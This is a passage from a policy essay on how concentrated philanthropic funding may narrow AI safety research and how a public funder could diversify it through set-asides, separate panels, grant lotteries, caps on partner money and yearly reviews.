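Such connections are normal in a small field, and an advisory board may have little say over individual grants. The connections show who talks to whom, but we can't infer from them how closely the funders' errors are correlated. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ratings could show how often its evaluators agree, but not how often they are wrong together.

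A small funder can still act before a large one. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people with budgets to give away through its website provided $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution and so was covered by Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund was raising money when it published this example, and naturally picked a success. The four were also insiders, including a researcher at Anthropic and someone who helped run MATS, which Coefficient funds. So a second group of decision-makers from the same community was still useful, at least for finding a project that the community would eventually like.

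### When donors lose money together

Donors can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their opinions about research. In *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, Leicht names Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX among the very few early funders of AI safety policy groups. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the charitable fund financed by its founder shut down. Some groups lost grants they had been promised, regardless of the quality of their work.

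Suppose two donors each supply half of a field's money, and each has a 10 per cent chance of going broke. The expected loss is 10 per cent of the money whether or not their fortunes are linked. But the chance of losing everything is 1 per cent if the risks are independent and 10 per cent if both fortunes consist of the same shares.

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders both depend on AI shares, so as new donors they offer less insurance than two with unrelated fortunes.

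Some funders have rules that reduce the problem. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and says that none of its dozen or more donors dominates. Coefficient and Good Ventures announced in October 2026 that, by default, they would keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The aim was to keep a financial interest from influencing their funding of AI policy. If those companies fail, the loss will also fall on a malaria charity instead of AI safety researchers.

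### Is a public fund independent if donors pay into it?

A government's tax revenue depends much less on the price of AI shares than the OpenAI Foundation's budget does. But a public fund with secure finances can still repeat the donors' mistakes.

The UK's Alignment Project receives money from Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so Zhang runs one of its backers and advises another. It also receives money from Halcyon Futures, which helps start new AI safety organisations. Most of the backers' contributions are unpublished, so we can't tell whether the programme could have gone ahead without these donors.

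The AI Security Institute's choice of projects looks fairly independent, since it relied on expert reviewers and a moderation board. Its choice of subject is less independent. The institute asked reviewers to compare alignment proposals, but nobody asked them whether alignment deserved the money more than research on the validity of safety tests. If the donors overrate alignment as a whole, even excellent reviewers won't correct that by picking the best alignment projects.

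A fund that takes no donor money can have similar ties to donors through its staff. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, founded the organisation where METR began as a project and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient. The center is also a partner in AI Forge. None of this suggests wrongdoing, and a government hiring experts in a small field can hardly avoid people with friends and spouses in it. But a programme funded entirely by taxpayers could be less independent of donors than one that accepts their money and leaves the decisions to people who have never worked with them.

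### A divided field

The best measurements of the research itself come from published papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 44.6 per cent matched only safety terms, 45.9 per cent only ethics terms and 9.5 per cent both.

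They then looked at who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Of the links between co-authors, 83.1 per cent joined two people in the same group. If the pure safety authors and pure ethics authors had chosen their co-authors at random, the figure would have been about half.

This figure seems to leave out people who work on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These shares imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the two groups. Links within a group are then 4.9 out of 5.9, or 83.1 per cent, only if links to anyone else are excluded. Yet 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers matched both sets of terms. Many of them may be specialists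 in practice, because one stray keyword could be enough to put someone in this mixed group. Still, the division is much clearer among pure specialists than among all authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller's evidence for fragile contact between safety and ethics researchers is weaker than it sounds. They found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two groups, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of it therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would happen in a united field too.

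A divided field can still contain a variety of ideas, and the division can even protect that variety. In Zollman's models, groups that hear less from each other sometimes take longer to abandon good ideas. If safety researchers have all overlooked something about how people use AI, ethics researchers may have noticed it.

That protection works only if the two groups study some of the same questions. If all the leading tests of whether AI can help someone make biological weapons share a flaw, even an independent researcher is unlikely to notice it if she studies bias in hiring software. Whether the catastrophic-risk agenda is a monoculture depends on how much variety there is within it, which Roytburg and Miller didn't measure. Their safety group also covers much more than catastrophic risk, since their safety terms include "autonomous systems" as well as "loss of control".

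### What the papers include and what they miss

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked for variety more directly. They searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, and selected 383 in all. The papers' vocabulary formed four clusters:

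- the effects of AI on people and society, including trust and accountability
- keeping systems safe while they learn by trial and error
- making systems that classify things accurate and reliable
- attacks on AI systems and defences against them

They also sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The most common of their eight types was "noise and outliers", such as an image classifier that fails when a picture is blurred. The least common was "undesirable behavior", for which their examples were a paper on agents that accept correction and one on agents that can rewrite their own code. Both topics are close to the donors' main concerns.

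So AI safety in this broad sense isn't a monoculture, and the subject that most worries the dominant donors was a small part of the peer-reviewed literature. But a search for "robust" will bring in many papers on blurred pictures. Someone who wants to know whether we could control a deceptive AI agent would find most of this variety irrelevant. The search also ended on 1 November 2023, before much of the recent growth in donors' spending.

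Both studies miss much of the work on catastrophic risk because its researchers often publish elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and company reports. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints and all discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow for work on the newest models. When the computer scientist David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

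That answer would worry anyone concerned about a monoculture, and it means the data omit the papers most likely to reveal one. Including them could show more variety, since online forums publish odd ideas that reviewers would reject. It could also show less, since the same few hundred people may be reading one another's posts.

One donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has brought in people with a wider view of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh helped choose its grants in 2025, on a panel called the Fairness Track. In 2026 that panel recommended $8 million of the main round's $63 million.

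### What insiders think

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews, asked AI safety experts what mistakes the movement had made. Common answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough, but the answers differed a lot. If everyone in the field thought alike, they would presumably have agreed more about what had gone wrong.

The LessWrong user aog writes in *aog's shortform* that views on artificial general intelligence are "suspiciously correlated", as if people had picked them up from friends and popular writing instead of working them out. aog adds that this isn't unique to AI, and praises Epoch AI for developing its own intellectual culture. Epoch is one of Coefficient's big grantees, so one donor can fund groups that think differently.

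Geoffrey Irving, later the UK institute's chief scientist, was doubtful when someone on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the field was close to a monoculture. He said he had arrived with different tools and intuitions, especially from his work on numerical algorithms. He also said he had talked with other safety researchers from the start and learned a great deal from them, so he never spent long developing his views alone. Those conversations probably helped his research, but they also show how quickly a newcomer's errors can become correlated with those of other researchers.

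Leicht writes about policy groups, not technical research, and he thinks they are much too alike. The same few funders chose which organisations to start, and the founders copied whatever had worked before. Most groups now do some research, publicise it and lobby on the basis of it. He worries mainly about the political risk, because when some groups fought for SB 1047, a Californian bill to regulate advanced AI, and lost, most of the others suffered from the backlash too. Leicht doesn't measure any of this, and he concedes that outsiders may see less variety than there is. But groups that only look alike still share much of the political risk, because a senator who can't tell two groups apart will blame both.

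He also suggests that concentrated funding may make organisations alike, and that this similarity may in turn make it harder for them to attract new money. A group that presents itself as an AI safety organisation has few funders to choose from, while one that works on labour or national security has many more.

Coefficient was slow to expand its technical safety grants, and this is the clearest case of one funder's error affecting the whole field. The Tactical Opportunities Fund acted earlier, but it gives less than a twentieth as much as Coefficient. An independent funder of that size can show that the larger one is wrong but cannot make up for the mistake.

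### Rival approaches

The main argument against calling the field a monoculture is that people worried about catastrophe disagree about how to prevent it. For example, Redwood Research tries to contain systems that may be hostile, while LawZero hopes to build a system with no hidden aims.

Researchers also attack one another's favourite methods. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, "misguided". He attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If he is right about the cause, this is a good example of funders narrowing a field. But Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its work in this area, which shows that a major laboratory can move away from a popular method. Transformer reported both Hendrycks's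 criticism and DeepMind's cutback in an article that criticises the insularity of a community whose main donor is also Transformer's main funder.

A list of approaches doesn't show how much money each one gets. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Coefficient is to give Redwood more than 500 times as much over two years. Other donors may fund corrigibility research too, and control may be more promising. But if nearly all the money went to one of ten approaches, the other nine would do little to protect the field if favoring that one turned out to be a mistake.

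Rival approaches can also share an assumption. Control, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities could all lose much of their value if the systems that eventually cause trouble work very differently from today's language models. Research on scheming has a more immediate problem with shared assumptions. A paper discussed by Transformer compares it to studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which researchers who hoped to find language were too ready to see it. The paper says that a small set of overlapping authors, all from one close community that expects very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the work claiming to find scheming. Their claims could still be right. But if two laboratories interpret an AI system's odd behaviour in the same way because they share that expectation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had started from different assumptions.

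## How could a public funder serve both aims?

A public funder usually can't tell which of a field's shared assumptions are wrong, but it can decide in advance how much of its budget depends on them. Science agencies and foundations in other fields have tried most of the methods it would need.

### A fixed share for neglected work

The simplest method is to reserve part of the budget. American agencies did this when they began to map the human genome, as Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) recount in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*. In 1988 James Watson, who ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised to spend some of the project's money on studying its effects on society. The share started at 3 per cent of the NIH genome centre's budget and reached 5 per cent in 1991. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum.

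Because the share was a percentage, the funding grew with the science budget, from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023. The 2023 figure comes from ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). Dolan and colleagues credit the research with helping to bring about a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and contributing to the evidence behind a Supreme Court ruling against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. Congress and the court might have acted anyway, but the record is respectable for a program that received a twentieth of the budget.

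The programme's main weakness was that it depended on the people it studied. In 1996 the genome centre's director, Francis Collins, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, who chaired the programme's working group, resigned over what she saw as the centre's interference in the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions. After an outside evaluation recommended restructuring the group, its other members resigned too. A government that sets aside money for research on whether safety tests are valid should therefore not let the team that runs the tests control the grants.

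Reserving money also doesn't ensure that anyone has a plan for it. A committee that assessed the programme for NHGRI, the genome centre's successor, said it was both too broad and too focused.

A fixed share can also outlast the reason for it. The NIH and Congress agreed to spend 10 per cent of the agency's budget on AIDS when most patients survived less than a year, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Less funding for AIDS*. The NIH kept to this for about 25 years. KFF's *NIH Announces Plans To Drop 10% Budget Set-Aside For HIV/AIDS Research* reports that the share was worth $3 billion a year when the agency dropped the rule in December 2015. If a share expired after, say, six years, someone would have to argue for it again.

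### Separate panels and open calls

Reserved money will still go to familiar work if the usual reviewers choose the grants. Ulrike Bischler, who ran a programme for unconventional research at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, says reviewers tend to seek consensus or to see proposals from the perspective of their own discipline (Knoke, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*). The other proposals in a round also affect decisions, according to research cited in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026). So a sociologist's proposal to interview hospital staff may look vague among mathematical proposals, even if it is good sociology.

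To avoid this, a funder can give each strand its own panel and budget. The NIH has had dedicated review panels for AIDS research, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track does something similar for a donor. Neither case shows that separate panels choose better projects. Separate panels may choose worse ones, since a panel with its own budget has little reason to admit that its last few proposals were weak.

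Peer review already tends to be biased against proposals that combine disciplines, according to *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021). Separate panels could make this worse if each sends such a proposal to the other. A funder could respond by letting applicants choose their panel and having a few reviewers sit on both.

The wording of a call also affects who can apply. The genome programme's first call, in 1989, included questions that a lawyer, a historian or a philosopher could answer, such as what society could learn from precedents and what the policy alternatives were. By September 1991 the programme had funded 25 grants. An AI funder could likewise ask whether an AI model's high score on a biology test predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory with its help, and let applicants propose a trial with students, a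 statistical analysis or a history of past weapons programmes.

But an open question may not be enough. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the genome programme's grants, and suggested that the NIH's standard type of research grant may have been partly responsible. A philosopher may need a year's salary and a library, while a trial needs participants and laboratory space, so the call should allow for both kinds of expense. It should also leave room for questions the funder hasn't thought of. In 2020, 68 per cent of the genome programme's spending went to projects whose subject the researchers had chosen themselves. By law, the AIDS research plan also had to provide for both invited and uninvited proposals, and for behavioural and social research.

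### Drawing lots

Even a suitable panel can't rank similar proposals reliably. Wang cites an Australian study of 620 funded grants, which found that 59 per cent would sometimes have lost with different reviewers. In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, then a random draw settles some of the close decisions. Funders have tried at least three versions.

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) draws lots only when proposals near the funding line are too close to separate. It tested a lottery in one career scheme from 2018 to 2020 and allowed lotteries in all its schemes from 2021. The president of its research council expected the change to affect "only very few applications", according to SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. An outside evaluation, SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), found that it affected an average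 of 6 per cent of all proposals submitted. Some panel members thought the share was far higher, and a minority felt that leaving a decision to luck meant abdicating responsibility.

The British Academy relies much more on chance. Its fellows check whether applications for small research grants are good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from the roughly 60 per cent that pass. Applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round, according to the academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 11 to 17 per cent of award holders, but they also rose from 13 to 19 per cent of applicants, so most of the change came from who applied. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it is too early to judge the research.

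The Volkswagen Foundation has the most useful evidence on quality because it ran a jury and a lottery side by side. From 2017 its jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round. The foundation then drew the same number by lottery from all the proposals the jury thought fundable, including the jury's favourites. Knoke reports that 60 per cent of projects in each group led to publications. Poorly represented subjects also won more grants, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025), a report from DORA, a campaign to reform research assessment. The comparison slightly favours the lottery, because the draw could also pick the jury's favourites and because publishing something is an undemanding test of quality.

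Lotteries discard some of the useful information in review scores. Wang studied 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference and compared ways of choosing which to rescue. When the number rescued equalled a tenth of those accepted, papers chosen by average review score later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than papers drawn at random. Choosing papers with one unusually keen reviewer did no better than chance, which counts against schemes that let a single reviewer overrule a panel. But Wang's lottery included weak papers that a funder would have removed first, about three in ten papers had no traceable citation record, and average citations are a poor guide to rare breakthroughs.

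Another flaw in lotteries like the British Academy's, as *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out, is that a clearly weaker proposal can beat a stronger one. The Swiss version largely avoids this.

Lotteries may save applicants some work, since they only have to meet a minimum standard and needn't polish a proposal until it beats every rival. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) makes this argument with a mathematical model but had no real-world comparison to test the model against. Total effort could still rise if applications nearly double, as the British Academy's did.

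For AI safety, a lottery makes sense for grants of perhaps £200,000 or less, especially in subjects where reviewers disagree about methods. It would be a reckless way to choose who gets £10 million for a laboratory. A lottery also can't correct a funder's choice of subject, because a study of hiring software wouldn't be eligible for a lottery for alignment research.

### Limits on partners' money

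A public programme that accepts donors' money can cap their share of its funding, as some of Coefficient Giving's grantees already do. With a 25 per cent cap, a programme with £15 million of public money could accept at most £5 million from donors.

Public programmes seem to rely on other safeguards. For example, a government department funds the British Academy's small grants jointly with the Leverhulme Trust, Wellcome and several smaller backers, including the accounting firm EY. The academy mentions no limit on these backers' share in its announcement, but the scheme's use of a lottery at least makes it hard for a backer to steer money to a favoured applicant.

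A limit on partners' share of funding can be expensive. The UK's Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million when new partners joined. Even if the whole £15 million had been public, limiting partners to 25 per cent of the total would have meant turning away £7 million, enough for about 15 projects at the programme's average award. Such a limit is easier to justify for partners with a stake in the results, such as AI companies, than for another government. It should also apply to each strand separately. Otherwise a company could stay under the limit for the whole programme while paying for nearly all of the programme's research on safety tests. Partners can also influence a programme through advice, so the funder would need a rule on who sits on its panels.

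### A yearly review

Fixed shares go out of date as donors change their plans. To keep up, a funder could follow a rule with three steps each year:

1. Map everyone's grants by topic. The funder publishes its categories first, spreads multi-year commitments over the years in which researchers will spend them, and has two people classify each large grant independently.
2. Estimate where the next unit of money would do most good. It takes the best proposals that each panel had to reject and asks a mixed group of reviewers to compare them. It also asks donors which ones they expect to fund anyway.
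3. Move a limited part of the budget, such as 10 per cent, towards the topics where the rejected proposals were strongest. The money comes from grants that are ending.

The second step matters most, because a small budget on the map could simply mean that nobody has a good idea.

The NIH's AIDS office worked similarly, but reviewed its own grants rather than donors'. The law required it to revisit its research plan at least once a year, according to the NIH Office of AIDS Research's *FY 2015 Trans-NIH Plan for HIV-Related Research*. A meeting report by COSSA, an American social science association, says the office examined grants that were about to expire or compete for renewal and decided which no longer deserved AIDS money. This freed funds for a new cure research programme. NIH's *Update on the Office of AIDS Research* adds that the office could also shift up to 3 per cent of AIDS funds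 between institutes.

One reason not to move the whole budget each year is that donors would react. If a donor knows the government will fill any gap at once, it can stop funding a subject it would otherwise have supported and leave the bill to taxpayers. A slow response makes this less attractive to a donor who cares about the subject.

The government and donors could also both move to fill the same gap. Suppose each has £10 million a year and gives it all to whichever of two subjects received less the year before. They will both choose the same subject, so each subject gets £20 million one year and nothing the next. A doctoral student needs three or four years of support, and a laboratory that has dismissed its staff can't easily rehire them. If the government instead started with an even split and moved only £1 million a year, neither subject would ever get less than £4 million a year.

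### Three ways to spend £100 million

In this illustrative example, a government has £100 million to spend over three years. Over the same period, other funders plan to give £300 million to catastrophic-risk research such as alignment and control, £15 million to evaluation science, and £45 million to sociotechnical and near-term harm research. The largest donor provides £60 million a year of the catastrophic-risk funding, £3 million a year of the evaluation funding, and none of the funding for sociotechnical and near-term harm research.

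- The amplifying rule puts all £100 million into catastrophic-risk research.
- The counterweight rule puts £40 million into evaluation science and £60 million into social research and present harms.
- The mixed rule guarantees £40 million, £20 million and £20 million to the three strands in that order. Two yearly reviews then allocate £10 million each. If nothing changes, they follow the same proportions, so the totals are £50 million, £25 million and £25 million.

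After the first year, the largest donor keeps giving the same amount, doubles it or stops giving. If the donor doubles its giving, the mixed programme splits the £20 million it allocates through reviews equally between the two smaller strands. If the donor stops, all £20 million goes to catastrophic-risk research. The table shows funding from all sources over three years, in millions of pounds, for catastrophic-risk research, evaluation science, and social research and present harms.

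| Rule | Donor carries on | Donor doubles | Donor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | 400, 15, 45 | 520, 21, 45 | 280, 9, 45 |
| Counterweight | 300, 55, 105 | 420, 61, 105 | 180, 49, 105 |
| Mixed | 350, 40, 70 | 460, 51, 75 | 240, 29, 65 |

If the donor doubles its funding, the amplifying programme becomes a smaller share of the total and may pay for projects the donor would now take on. If the donor leaves, the counterweight programme has no money for a control laboratory about to close. The mixed programme's £20 million would cover about 44 projects at the Alignment Project's average award, which could keep some good teams together. But catastrophic-risk research would still have lost £120 million, and none of the three programmes is large enough to replace it.

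We can score the results with the logarithmic formula from the allocation model, extended to three strands. Suppose the two strands other than catastrophic-risk research have equal weight. Then, whatever the donor does, the mixed rule scores highest if catastrophic-risk research has a weight of 0.8, the amplifying rule if the weight is 0.95, and the counterweight if it is 0.5. So in this example the best rule depends more on the minister's own judgement of the risks than on what the donor does next.

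The yearly reviews add little. With the weight at 0.8, moving the £20 million rather than keeping the original proportions is worth about as much as £3.6 million of extra funding when the donor leaves, and almost nothing when the donor doubles its funding. Most of the mixed rule's advantage comes from the guaranteed shares. The reviews would be worth more over ten years, or if the rejected proposals showed that the minister had been wrong about a strand.

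### Too little of everything

Critics can say that a mixed portfolio lets a funder avoid choosing. A minister may give something to everyone so that nobody is upset, and the shares may reflect who lobbied hardest. The genome programme partly supports this criticism. Participants and outside observers saw its share for ethics research as a political tax that Watson was willing to pay, and in 1996 the sociologist Troy Duster called the split of 95 to 5 absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?"

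But 5 per cent and 50 per cent are very different choices, and a minister who publishes the shares has to defend them. She can also say what would change her mind, such as a panel failing to find enough good proposals for two years. A minister who believes one strand matters far more than the others should still choose a pure portfolio, as the scores above suggest.

Each part of a £100 million programme seems large enough to matter, contrary to the other half of the objection. Britain's systemic safety programme funded only 20 projects, with at most £200,000 each, and a £25 million share would pay for 125 grants of that size. The genome programme also suggests that a small, steady budget can build a field, although it took 18 years from the first grants to the law on genetic discrimination.

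The objection is much stronger for a £5 million programme. A quarter of that, £1.25 million, might pay for four or five serious studies with human participants, but not for anyone to connect them. A funder with that budget should spend all of it on one neglected question, unless it thinks donors have badly underfunded their own agenda.
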